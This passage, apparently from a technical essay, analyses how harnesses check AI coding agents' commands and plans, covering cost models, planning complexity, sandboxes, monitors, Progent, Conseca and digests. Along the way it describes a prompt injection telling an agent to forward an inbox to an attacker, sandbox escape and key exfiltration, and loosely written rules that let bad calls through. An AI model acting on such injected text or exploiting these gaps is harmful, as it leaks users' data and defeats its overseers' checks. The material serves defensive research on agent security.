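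A harness could avoid part of the problem by parsing the command line itself, without a shell, and passing the operating system the same list of arguments it had checked. No second parser could then interpret the line differently. But the program that receives the list still interprets its own options, and may accept abbreviations or alternative spellings that the rule's author did not know about.

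### How far a richer surface goes

An obvious reply to the state-dependence proof is to give the checker more than the command, such as the full path of every file, the contents of the script the command runs, and the state of the repository.

The proof covers this case with a small change. Let $\varphi(t, s)$ be everything the checker reads. If $\varphi(t, s_1) = \varphi(t, s_2)$ but the effect is acceptable in only one of the two states, the checker is wrong in one of them. Each extra piece of information lets the checker distinguish some pairs of states but not others.

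Resolving paths separates some of them. *CARE* expands abbreviations for the home folder, follows symbolic links up to a limit and distinguishes reading from writing, so it can treat writing to a system file as riskier than reading it. This would catch the link in the `cp` example. Resolving paths does not show what `npm test` does, because the path of `npm` is the same in every project.

Reading the script that a command runs reveals more than reading the command alone. If the script is short and calls only standard programs with fixed arguments, its contents may be enough to show what it will do. This is harder when a script calls other scripts, compiled programs that a text reader can't interpret, or code that it downloads or assembles while running. Smaragdakis, who researches program analysis at the University of Athens, maintains in his slides that no practical analysis of whole programs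 without running them is sound. He blames dynamic features such as loading code during a run, and says that published proofs of soundness apply to a limited version of the language.

Wu and colleagues tested a checker of this type on 102 tasks whose tools secretly damage a file, and on a harmless version of each task that differs only in the tool's code. One model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep and up to 16 files and 32 kilobytes in total, and predicted the effects. An approving model then received the prediction and the conversation.

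Predictions based on reading the code reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 17.6% to 3.9%. The approver still blocked 61.8% of the tasks' harmless counterparts, the same share as without the predictions.

Missing information only partly explains why the approver blocked harmless twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model could not read. But it also blocked nearly half of the twins whose tool was a single readable script, even though the harmless code could be inspected. Wu and colleagues think a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. The test used one model and ran each task once, so a model better at reading code might clear more of the readable scripts. It would still have little information about the compiled programs.

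Some relevant facts are also outside the repository. A command that installs a package runs whatever the package server supplies at that moment, and a deployment script may behave differently depending on the state of a remote server.

A check is no longer a pure surface check if its verdict can change while the command's text stays the same. Claude Code already departs slightly from a pure surface check by looking up symbolic links. Such a check can still judge form, for example by accepting a script only if its contents exactly match an approved version. If the checker instead reads the script to work out what it will do, it judges the script by its predicted effect.

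A checker that predicts effects is slower and harder to read than text rules, and it also needs the state to stay unchanged between the check and the run. If another process changes the script after the checker has read it and before the shell runs it, the checker has judged a different program from the one that runs. *CARE* leaves protection against such changes to the surrounding system, which would have to lock the files or run the command on a private copy of them.

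## What it costs to check the effects of a plan

A checker that determines what effects a command will have does part of a reviewer's job. The time it saves depends on how large that part is and how often the result lets a plan run without a reviewer.

### The parts of a plan review

To review a plan fully, a reviewer predicts what it will cause, judges whether those results serve the purpose at an acceptable risk, and considers whether another plan would do better. *Course of Action Analysis*, a US Army lesson plan on the Federation of American Scientists' website, divides the work in a similar way. Staff officers predict how a battle will unfold by war-gaming each action, reaction and counteraction. They check separately whether the plan is suitable and feasible, and only then whether it is acceptable. If they change the plan, they repeat the suitability and feasibility checks.

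An effects check, like a review, requires predicting what the plan will do. The checker then compares the predicted effects with a criterion written earlier, instead of judging them, and doesn't consider alternatives. Suppose a review takes ten minutes, with seven for prediction, two for judgment and one for alternatives. If the comparison takes one minute, the effects check takes eight. If the criterion is the scope of the user's request, the checker has to make the two-minute judgment instead, and the check takes nine.

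Predicting a plan's effects takes most of the review time when the purpose is plain and there is one obvious method. With a software library upgrade, for example, everyone agrees on the aim, and the reviewer mainly needs to work out what will break. But if the plan is to email every customer about an outage, the effect is obvious, and the reviewer spends the time deciding whether to send the email at all and whether a notice on the website would be better. Checking the effects of that plan would be quick, but it would not answer either question.

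### When checking first saves time

Let $r$ be the cost of reviewing a plan, $e$ the cost of checking its effects, and $a$ the share of plans that the effects check admits. Every plan incurs the cost of the check, and the plans that fail it then go to a reviewer. The average cost per plan is

$$e + (1-a)\,r.$$

This is less than $r$, the cost of reviewing everything, only if

$$e < a\,r.$$

The check must therefore cost less than the reviews it prevents. Some illustrative numbers, in minutes, show how sharply the result depends on $e$:

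| Procedure | $e$ | $a$ | Average cost per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | | | 10 |
| Check effects first, slow check | 8 | 0.7 | 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 11 |
| Check effects first, fast check | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.05 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.05 |

The slow check admits 70% of plans but still wastes time, because the other 30% take eighteen minutes each. It would have to admit more than 80% to save time. The fast check takes three seconds, and almost all of the remaining time goes to reviewing the plans it rejects.

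The formula assumes that the reviewer starts from nothing after a failed check. If the checker passes on its findings and they save the reviewer $s$ minutes, the average time falls to $e + (1-a)(r-s)$. With the slow check and $s = 6$, this is 9.2 minutes, slightly less than reviewing everything would take. However, a reviewer who relies on the checker's prediction will also repeat its mistakes.

False rejects lower $a$. Wu and colleagues' approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. If a person had reviewed each blocked task, $a$ would have been about 0.38 for the harmless tasks, and a check before a ten-minute review would have saved time only if it took less than four minutes. The researchers designed these tasks to look suspicious, so $a$ should be higher for ordinary work.

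Someone also has to write the template. If that takes two hours and each fast check saves 6.95 minutes, the template starts saving time overall at the eighteenth plan.

So far $e$ and $r$ are in the same unit, which is misleading if a machine does the check and a person does the review. Eight minutes of computing may cost a few cents, although the agent has to wait for the result. A review can also delay other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI drafts while other tasks wait, and counts the delay to those tasks as part of the burden of a review. In this model, reviewing is worthwhile only above a threshold, which rises as the queue gets more congested. A ten-minute review that holds up three other requests causes forty minutes of delay in total, counting its own ten. These delays make a machine's effects check more attractive, but they don't change the comparison if the same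 person does the check and the review, because the queue then inflates $e$ and $r$ equally.

Figures on how long a membership check takes are rare, but US environmental law provides some. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their actions. Some categories of action, called categorical exclusions, need only the lightest review because agencies have found that they do not normally have significant effects. The agency thus defines the class by kind of action and justifies it by observed effects. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) reports that the lightest review takes days or weeks.

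The US Forest Service has been slower. Forest Policy Pub's *USFS NEPA Study* (2020) quotes an analysis of 33,976 Forest Service decisions between 2005 and 2018, in which 82.3% of projects fitted a categorical exclusion and 1.9% went through the fullest review, an environmental impact statement. E&E News' *Study counters claim that NEPA hobbles projects* (2020) reports the same research team's finding that the average exclusion took three months in one Arkansas forest and more than a year around Lake Tahoe. Impact statements took a year and a half in the Black Hills of South Dakota and three and a half years elsewhere.

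The membership check therefore took roughly 7% as long as a full review when the fastest exclusions are compared with the slowest statements, and more than two-thirds as long when the slowest exclusions are compared with the fastest statements. With $a$ at 0.82, the check saves time even at the second ratio, but not much. The comparison is rough because it mixes different forests and because most of the excluded projects would probably have needed something less than an impact statement. The times are also calendar times, which include waiting. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies do not routinely track what these analyses cost.

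### A free filter in front

A surface criterion can reduce the number of plans that reach an expensive effects check. Suppose a filter on the text of the commands passes a share $p$ of plans to the effects check and sends the rest straight to review. The effects check admits a share $q$ of the plans it receives. If the filter costs nothing, the average cost per plan is

$$p\,e + (1 - pq)\,r.$$

With illustrative values of $r = 10$ minutes, $e = 4$ minutes, $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.9$, the effects check takes an average of 1.6 minutes per plan and the reviews take 6.4. The total is 8.0 minutes, compared with 10 for reviewing every plan. Without the filter, the effects check would run on every plan, and if it admitted the same ones, the total would rise to 4 + 6.4 = 10.4 minutes.

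The saving condition is now $e < q\,r$, which no longer depends on $p$. A filter that passes only a small share of plans can therefore still be worth having, provided the effects check admits most of the plans that pass the filter. The filter admits nothing by itself in this role, so its only mistakes are false rejects. A command such as `npm test` that passes the filter still gets an effects check before it can run.

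The example leaves out the cost of these false rejects by assuming that the effects check would have admitted none of the plans the filter removed. Suppose it would have admitted a share $u$ of them. Checking each of those plans would cost $e$ and save $u\,r$ on average, so the filter should remove a group of plans only if $e > u\,r$. With the numbers above, it should remove only groups in which the check would admit fewer than 40% of the plans.

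The same problem arises in databases when a query applies several conditions to each row. Hellerstein and Stonebraker, in *Predicate Migration*, observed that older systems treated conditions as taking no time to check and applied them in more or less any order, which fails once users can write slow conditions. A widely used rule gives each condition the rank $(s-1)/c$, where $s$ is the share of rows that pass and $c$ is the time taken to check each row, and applies the condition with the lowest rank first.

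The rule also applies to plans if the checks are independent, because a plan that fails any check goes to the same review. For example, a half-minute model check that passes 80% of plans has rank −0.4, and a four-minute trial run that passes 36% has rank −0.16, so the model check should go first. The two checks then take 3.7 minutes per plan on average, compared with about 4.2 in the reverse order, even though the trial run removes far more plans.

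### Counting the harm that gets through

The formulas so far include only the time spent on checking, so a check that instantly approved every plan would look ideal. They should also include the loss from harmful plans that the check approves.

For a single decision, a checker again has to weigh the probability of harm against the burden of a review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) does this for a system that either releases an answer or sends it to a person.

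Reviewers also miss things. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads financial documents, adds the probability $h$ that an error remains after the review. Let $d$ be the probability of an error without review and $L$ the loss it causes. A review then lowers the expected loss only if

$$d > h + \frac{r}{L}.$$

If the loss is eight hours and a ten-minute review leaves a 2% error rate, the threshold is about 4%. Because $L$ and $h$ vary, no single threshold suits every action. The paper adds that reviewers differ in skill and can introduce errors of their own.

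The same terms extend the cost of an approved class. Let $f$ be the share of admitted plans that do harm, and let $h$ now be the share of those same admitted plans that would have done harm even after a review. Checking effects first is better overall if

$$e + a\,(f-h)\,L < a\,r.$$

The table gives the largest extra share of harmful plans, $f-h$, that each procedure can admit before it becomes worse than reviewing everything. Review still takes ten minutes.

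| Procedure | Average checking cost | If a harmful plan costs 8 hours | If it costs 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects check, $e = 0.05$, $a = 0.7$ | 3.05 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 970 |
| Free filter, then effects check with $e = 4$ | 8.0 | 1 in 86 | 1 in 1,730 |
| Effects check, $e = 8$, $a = 0.7$ | 11 | None | None |

A faster check can meet the condition with a higher error rate because it saves more time. Attentive reviewers make $h$ small, which makes the condition hard to meet. Where people have stopped reading the prompts, $h$ approaches $f$, and an automatic check adds little harm or may even prevent some.

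### How hard it is to verify a plan

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that find sequences of actions, have studied how the work of verifying a plan grows with the size of the problem. In their standard model, a state is a set of facts, such as "`build/` exists". Each action has preconditions that must hold before it, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. Running an action in state $s$ gives the new state

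$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}) \cup \text{add}.$$

Verifying a plan from a known starting state is easy. The checker goes through the actions in order, confirms that each one's preconditions hold, updates the state, and looks at the final state at the end. A plan with twenty steps needs twenty updates. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) and *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) both note that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

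This result assumes that someone has already listed what each action adds and deletes. Such a list is easy to write for `mkdir`, which creates a folder. For `npm test`, the list depends on the project's script, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method to derive it. The hard part of checking the effects of real commands is therefore finding the effects of each step, since combining them takes little computation.

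Checking a plan is harder when the starting state is unknown and the plan must work from every possible one. Some actions have conditional effects, which occur only if certain facts hold. For example, `make clean` deletes `src/` only if the project's Makefile includes a command to do so. Brafman and Hoffmann prove in *Conformant Planning via Heuristic Forward Search* that deciding whether a given fact is certain to hold after a sequence of such actions is coNP-complete. One starting state that leaves the fact false is enough to show that it is not certain. Confirming such a state is quick, but no known method always finds one quickly. With 20 unknown yes-or-no facts there can be about a million starting states, and with 60 there can be more than a billion billion.

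Brafman and Hoffmann translate the plan into a logical formula and use a solver to look for a starting state from which the plan would leave the fact false, so the checker doesn't have to try every starting state. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the fact is certain. They found this practical on their test problems, where the actions' effects did not interact in very complicated ways. If effects never depend on the state, the checker can keep a list of the facts that are certain instead of using a solver.

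Some plans also remove the uncertainty themselves. Fang, Zhan and colleagues, in *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning*, describe a robot that must reach the centre of a five-by-five grid without knowing where it starts. It moves left four times and up four times, which puts it in the top left corner wherever it started. It then moves right twice and down twice. Their planner, which also verifies plans with a logic solver, solved 989 of 1,179 test problems with uncertain starting states, compared with 784 for the best rival.

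The two versions of the problem correspond to two times when a plan can be approved. Someone who approves a plan in advance, for use in any project, needs it to be acceptable from every starting state. A checker that runs just before the plan does, on the same machine, can usually read the relevant facts from the disk and needs to consider only one state. Checking at that point is much easier, except when the plan depends on facts on remote servers that the checker cannot see.

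### Fitting a plan to a template

A template for a whole plan can be hierarchical. For example, "publish a release" might consist of "build", "test" and "upload", and the agent can do each step in several ways. Planning researchers call such a template a hierarchical task network. Behnke and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given sequence of actions fits one is NP-complete. If someone shows how the actions fit, a checker can confirm it quickly, but finding the fit may take a long search.

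Their proof turns a known hard problem into a template. Imagine a town with five junctions and six streets, where a camera at a junction covers every street that meets there. Can three cameras cover all the streets? To ask this as a question about templates, take a plan of 30 actions, six for each junction, and a template with three kinds of slot:

- One slot for each street, which takes one action from the junction at either end.
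- Two blocks, each of which takes all six actions of a single junction.
- Twelve spare slots, which take any action.

The two blocks use up the actions of two junctions, so the street slots must be filled with actions from the other three. The plan fits the template exactly when some three junctions cover every street. Any fast method of fitting plans to templates would therefore also solve the camera problem, which is NP-complete.

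None of the actions in this proof has preconditions or effects. The difficulty comes entirely from deciding which action fills which role, so checking the form of a whole plan can be hard too. Form is easy to check for single commands, but for plans this claim needs the condition that the template fixes the order of its steps. Behnke and colleagues show that checking whether a plan fits the template then takes polynomial time, because it amounts to parsing a sentence with a grammar. Lin and colleagues prove that the check becomes PSPACE-hard if a hierarchical template can contain variables, and most researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

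Checking a plan's effects does not show whether a shorter plan would reach the same goal. Lin and colleagues show that, in the standard model, confirming that no shorter plan exists is coNP-complete, even though confirming that the plan itself works is easy. Allowing the plan to be a fixed number of steps longer than the best one does not make the check easier. Human reviewers rarely attempt this and instead compare the plan with one or two others that come to mind.

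Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, study a wildcard defined by its effects. It stands for any sequence of actions that produces a stated change, and it is valid only if such a sequence exists in every state that meets its conditions. Deciding whether a wildcard is valid is PSPACE-complete, but this has to be done only once, when the template is written.

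| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does the plan work from this state? | Polynomial |
| Is a given fact certain after the plan, from every possible state? | coNP-complete |
| Does the plan fit a hierarchical template with a fixed order? | Polynomial |
| Does the plan fit a hierarchical template with a free order? | NP-complete |
| Does the plan fit a hierarchical template with variables? | PSPACE-hard |
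| Is there no shorter plan? | coNP-complete |
| Is a wildcard defined by effects valid? | PSPACE-complete |

These results describe how the worst cases grow with the size of the problem. If an agent's plan has ten commands and the template has a handful of roles, a computer can try every way of fitting the plan to the template in well under a second. The results matter more for large templates meant to cover many projects, and they explain why there is little reason to expect a general procedure that quickly verifies any plan against any template.

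### Why approving the steps does not approve the plan

Most harnesses check one tool call at a time. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines the task as deciding, before the next action runs, whether it is unsafe given the user's request and the history so far. The rules that users write for Codex and Claude Code are simpler because they generally check the call without its history.

Suppose an agent needs to read customer files for support work and post to a public bug tracker to report faults, so its company pre-approves both kinds of action. If the agent then pastes part of a customer file into a bug report, it discloses the customer's data using only approved actions.

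A rule applied to each call separately can prevent this only by sending every reading or every posting to review, and nearly all of those reviews would be unnecessary. If the rule allows the reading in one plan and the posting in another, it also allows both in the same plan, because it doesn't take earlier calls into account.

Two plans with the same steps can have different effects if the order differs. *SOCpilot* (2026), on AI assistance for security teams, gives the example of restoring a compromised computer before the forensic analysis. A sound plan includes both steps, but restoring the computer first may destroy the evidence.

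A checker that keeps the history could do better by marking the session once the agent has read a customer file, then requiring a review before any public post. This takes little work, but it holds up every later bug report, even one about a spelling mistake. To tell harmless reports from those that reveal customer data, the checker has to determine whether the text of the post depends on the contents of the file.

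A single run may not show whether a plan leaks information from a customer file to the public. Suppose the plan publishes a post that reads "Export fails for 212 records". The number may have come from the customer file or from the program's own log, and a record of the run may not show which. One test is to run the plan on two copies that differ only in the customer file and compare the posts. If the posts differ, and nothing else varied between the runs, information has flowed from the file to the public. This takes two trial runs instead of one, and two identical posts do not prove that a third file would give the same post. *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) studies properties that relate several runs of a system, including rules on the flow of information. For one family of these properties, it shows that verification is closely related to finding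 a plan that works however its actions' unpredictable effects turn out.

Even a checker that tracks data may be unable to detect that the data is confidential. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines actions that look reasonable and are within the user's permissions, but break an organisation's policy because of a fact unavailable to the model. The tools return ordinary business data with no label showing its status. The paper concludes that the main obstacle is often this missing information, which better reasoning would not supply.

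*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it runs. The agent first submits an ordered list of steps, giving each step's tool, arguments, required permissions, kind of side effect and estimated cost, and whether it is irreversible or sensitive. The monitor can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or return it for repair. When a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, a separate scoring step decides between blocking it and asking the user. Compared with rules alone, this raised the share of plans that received the right response by 27.3 percentage points.

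Such a monitor can detect when an agent plans to read something before posting. But it requires the agent to commit to a plan, which agents seldom do, and it must check the plan again if the plan changes.

### A database migration

An agent might plan a migration (a change to the structure of a database) that renames the column `email` to `contact_email` in a table of customers, along with an update to the application that uses it. The immediate effects would be easy to record, as they are some edited files, one changed table definition and no changed rows. A checker could compare the table definitions before and after in a couple of minutes, mostly spent setting up a copy of the database.

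The downstream effects depend on what else reads the column. If a billing service looks up customers' addresses at two in the morning and a report does so at the end of each month, both would fail after the renaming, even though an afternoon test of the application would pass. To observe these failures, a checker would have to run copies of both programs and simulate their schedules. To predict them, it would have to search every service's code for uses of the column, including queries that a program assembles while running and code that belongs to another company.

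Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a full review takes 40 minutes:

| Part of the review | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Confirm the change to the table | 2 |
| Find out what depends on the column | 28 |
| Judge the result against the purpose | 5 |
| Consider alternatives | 5 |

An effects check that covers the dependent services takes 30 minutes for the prediction and perhaps one for the comparison. Since a review takes 40 minutes, the check saves time only if it admits more than 77.5% of migrations. If it admits half of them, the average time per migration is 31 + 20 = 51 minutes, and the company would save time by skipping the check and reviewing every migration.

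An effects check limited to the table takes two minutes. If it admits 90% of migrations, the average time per migration falls to six minutes. But if 5% of the admitted migrations break some service and each failure takes up 16 hours of the affected teams' time, the expected loss is about 43 minutes per migration. The total is then 49 minutes, assuming that a full review would have caught every failure. The shorter check saves time over full review only if fewer than about 4% of the admitted migrations break something.

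Full review can even take less time than the thorough effects check. An experienced reviewer may see at once that the team could add `contact_email` as a second column, keep the two in step while each service moves over, and delete the old column when nothing has read it for a few months. Asking for that plan takes five minutes, and the reviewer doesn't have to finish the 28-minute search, because no service loses a column it still depends on. An effects check can't skip the search this way, because its only task is to establish what the proposed plan would do.

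## Ways to make effects cheaper to check

Predicting what an action will do takes the most work in an effects check. A harness can avoid some of that work by limiting in advance what a command can change, or by getting the answer from someone who already knows the effects. All five techniques below handle immediate effects much better than downstream consequences.

### A sandbox as an effects criterion

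A text rule determines whether a command may run, while a sandbox lets it run and has the operating system block changes that cross a boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing in Claude Code, describes two boundaries. A command can read and write in the current folder but can't modify files outside it. Its internet traffic must pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which connects only to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Both limits also apply to every script and program the command starts.

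A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's private keys. Without the file limit, it could tamper with its surroundings, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

The boundary is itself an effects criterion: "changes no file outside this folder and contacts only approved servers". If $B$ is the set of effects that meet it, then inside a working sandbox

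$$E(t, s) \in B \quad \text{for every command } t \text{ and every state } s.$$

The state-dependence proof relies on a state in which the command breaks the criterion, and no such state exists here. The harness can therefore accept `npm test` without reading the test script, so the check takes almost no computation.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. The company gave no sample size or period. The figure measures how many actions the sandbox boundary moved into the approved class, not changes in harm. Users approve more than 90% of prompts, so they would probably have approved most of the ones that sandboxing removed.

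Those actions were acceptable if everything in $B$ is also in $C$, the set of effects the user would accept. For `make clean` it isn't, because the source folder `src/` lies inside the project, and a sandbox that allows writes anywhere in the project also allows the harmful recipe to delete it. Allowing writes only in `build/` would prevent the deletion, but it would also stop the agent from editing source code. The boundary would have to change from one command to the next, and choosing the right one for each command again requires predicting its effects.

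Sandboxes also block legitimate work. A harmless command may need a package from a server that nobody has approved, or may keep temporary files in the user's home folder. Claude Code then notifies the user, who can allow the access, and Codex's allow rules exist partly to let such commands run outside the sandbox. How much legitimate work a fixed limit blocks depends on how tight it is. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an agent 20 office tasks involving files and email. It completed 14 on average with no restrictions and none under a rule that blocked every change, because every task required writing something.

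A network boundary controls where data goes but not which data is sent. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, so a sandbox that allows connections to GitHub allows the agent to send code to a stranger's repository. In the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy handles `git` and checks details such as whether a push goes to the configured branch. It also keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to a request only after checking it. Anthropic has since written that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in containment, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that some used network paths that the design permitted.

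### What a monitor can enforce

Some of these limits are engineering problems, but others apply to any mechanism of this kind. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor has information about the steps so far, but not about what the program will do next or what it would have done with different inputs.

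Let $\sigma$ be a run of the program, meaning its sequence of steps, and let $P(\sigma)$ mean that the run is acceptable. A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- It judges each run alone, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- No continuation can redeem an unacceptable beginning $\tau$. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor has to prevent $\tau$ itself:

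$$\neg P(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg P(\tau\sigma) \text{ for every continuation } \sigma$$

- Every unacceptable run is already unacceptable after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some particular bad thing never happens. "This program writes nothing outside `build/`" is a safety property, because the first write outside the folder violates it permanently.

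Schneider's standard example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", so it needs to store only one bit. It switches to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it blocks every message. Monitoring also takes little computation here, because a program already has to call the operating system to open a file, and the monitor can run its check then. A policy that required inspecting every machine instruction could take a great deal of computation. The rule works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including the obscure ones.

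Downstream consequences fall outside this class for several reasons. A rule against revealing a customer file in a bug report does not meet the first condition, because checking it requires comparing runs. A requirement that the website eventually come back does not meet the third, because the site might still recover no matter how long it has been down.

"The website is never down for more than a minute" meets all three conditions, but a monitor still can't enforce it because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. If `make clean` has deleted the pages of a live site, halting `make` doesn't bring them back, and the minute still runs out. The billing service's failure in the migration example is even harder for a monitor to prevent, since it happens hours after the monitored command has finished, in a program that the monitor isn't watching.

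A monitor can forbid an immediate effect that stands in for the consequence, such as deleting any folder that a web server reads. Schneider notes that a stricter policy like this prevents the harm but may also forbid harmless runs, and at the extreme forbids everything. The rule against deleting those folders, for example, would also block a deletion during planned maintenance, when the site is already off. He adds that operating systems state their rules in terms of files and connections, which describe a program's needs only coarsely. Boundaries that suit one purpose will therefore block some legitimate work even if the sandbox has no bugs.

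Two monitors used together enforce both of their policies, so a team can add boundaries one at a time. A monitor that can hold actions and release them later can enforce some policies that a monitor without this ability can't, which is one reason to stage changes before keeping them.

### Tools whose calls state the whole change

A tool narrower than the shell can make an action's effect clear from the call itself. For example, `send_email(to, subject, body)` only sends email, and its arguments specify nearly everything that varies. Comparing the `to` field with a list of colleagues shows whether the email would go only to them, and takes no longer than any other text check.

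*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places such a check between an agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid tool calls depending on their arguments. Forbid rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message explaining the refusal, so it can try something else.

In the Progent paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains a prompt injection, a command hidden in material the agent reads, which tells it to forward the whole inbox to `eve@evil.com`. By then the policy allows the agent to read the 20 latest emails and message the Slack user `alice`, but no rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the forwarding. The agent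 still posts the summary.

A person can't write a new policy for every request, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The model reads untrusted emails to do this, so an attacker could fool it too. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

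$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change needs approval. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist. It looks for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ doesn't. No such call exists if the change limits Slack messages to `alice`, but the solver finds one if the change adds `send_email`, whatever the model's reason for proposing it.

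Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent. In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion of the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy was never changed, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read.

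These results are strong, but they apply to a particular threat. An injected instruction usually requires a tool or recipient that the task doesn't need, which is visible in the call. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only calls the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones.

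*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a language model to filter out hostile instructions when it updates the policy. The solver partly addresses this, since a fooled model can propose an expansion of the policy but can't apply it silently. The objection still applies wherever someone turns on automatic approval.

Conseca, a system Tsai and Bagdasarian built at Google, uses a model to write one fixed policy for each request. The model gets only the request and information that outsiders are unlikely to control, such as folder names and the addresses of the company's users. It gives a reason for each rule so that people can audit it. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. When the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy allows `send_email` to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent",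 and blocks `delete_email`.

The agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks on average under Conseca, compared with 12.2 under a fixed rule that blocked only deletion. The two differed in how they handled a planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about security problems. An unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. The test used one attack on made-up tasks, so it is more a demonstration of the idea than a measure of its reliability.

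Conseca shares two weaknesses with the text rules discussed earlier. It checks one action at a time, so a flood of individually acceptable emails would pass. Its conditions are also patterns, which are easy to write too loosely. In the paper's example, the pattern for the sender is `alice`. The function that applies it accepts a match anywhere in the text, so a sender named `malice` would also pass.

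Even with a narrow tool, some effects depend on the state of the world. An email to a mailing list reaches whoever is on the list that day. If a tool takes a shell command as its argument, a condition on that argument is an ordinary text rule, with all the problems of a rule allowing `npm test`. An office assistant may not need a shell, but a coding agent has to run the code it writes.

### Fixing the program with a digest

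Where the agent does need to run programs, a harness can at least make sure that the same command always runs the same program. When a person approves a test script, the harness records the script's digest, a short number computed from the file's contents, and it recomputes the digest before each run. If the two match, the script is the one the person approved. SHA-256, a common way to compute digests, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest.

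Computing the digest of a small script takes well under a millisecond, and one careful reading covers every run until the file changes. If reading a script and working out its effects takes 20 minutes, and the script runs 400 times before anyone edits it, the reading time averages three seconds per run.

The effect can still vary, for several reasons:

- A script may load other files or call other programs. The digest has to cover all of them, including the program that interprets the script. A container image packs a program together with its libraries and tools, so one digest can cover the set.
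- The same code can act on different inputs. Suppose the recipe for `make clean` is `rm -rf $(OUT)` and the Makefile doesn't define `OUT`. `make` then takes the value from the user's environment. The same Makefile, with the same digest, deletes `build/` on one machine and `src/` on another.
- The clock, remote servers and anything the program downloads are outside the digest.

Digests also produce false rejects, because fixing a typo in a comment changes the digest just as adding code that deletes data does. A coding agent may rewrite tests many times a day. If each version runs five times, the 20-minute reading averages four minutes per run, which is far too long for a routine test. The technique suits programs that an agent uses but doesn't edit, such as a company's release script.

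A matching digest also doesn't show that the code was safe. If the reviewer missed a flaw, every later run repeats it. Similarly, a digital signature shows who supplied a program, not whether it is safe. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), calls relying on signatures weak, since even trusted people and their compilers make errors and may act maliciously.

### Evidence that is cheap to check

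In Necula's alternative, the recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The supplier does the hard work of writing the proof just once, and the recipient has to trust only a small proof checker and its own policy.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give an example in which users install small programs in the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel keeps a table with one entry for each process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. An installed program may read its own entry, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. Write $a$ for the entry's address, $\text{rd}(x)$ for "reading address $x$ is allowed" and $\text{wr}(x)$ for "writing to $x$ is allowed". Apart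 from some technical details, the kernel promises each program that

$$\text{rd}(a) \land \text{rd}(a+8) \land (\text{tag} \neq 0 \Rightarrow \text{wr}(a+8)).$$

Suppose a user supplies this program:

1. Load the tag.
2. If the tag is 0, go to step 4.
3. Write a new value to the data word.
4. Stop.

The kernel works backwards through the steps to find the condition under which all of them are allowed. Step 3 needs $\text{wr}(a+8)$. Step 2 skips step 3 when the tag is 0, so permission to write matters only when the tag isn't 0. Step 1 needs permission to read the tag. The condition is therefore

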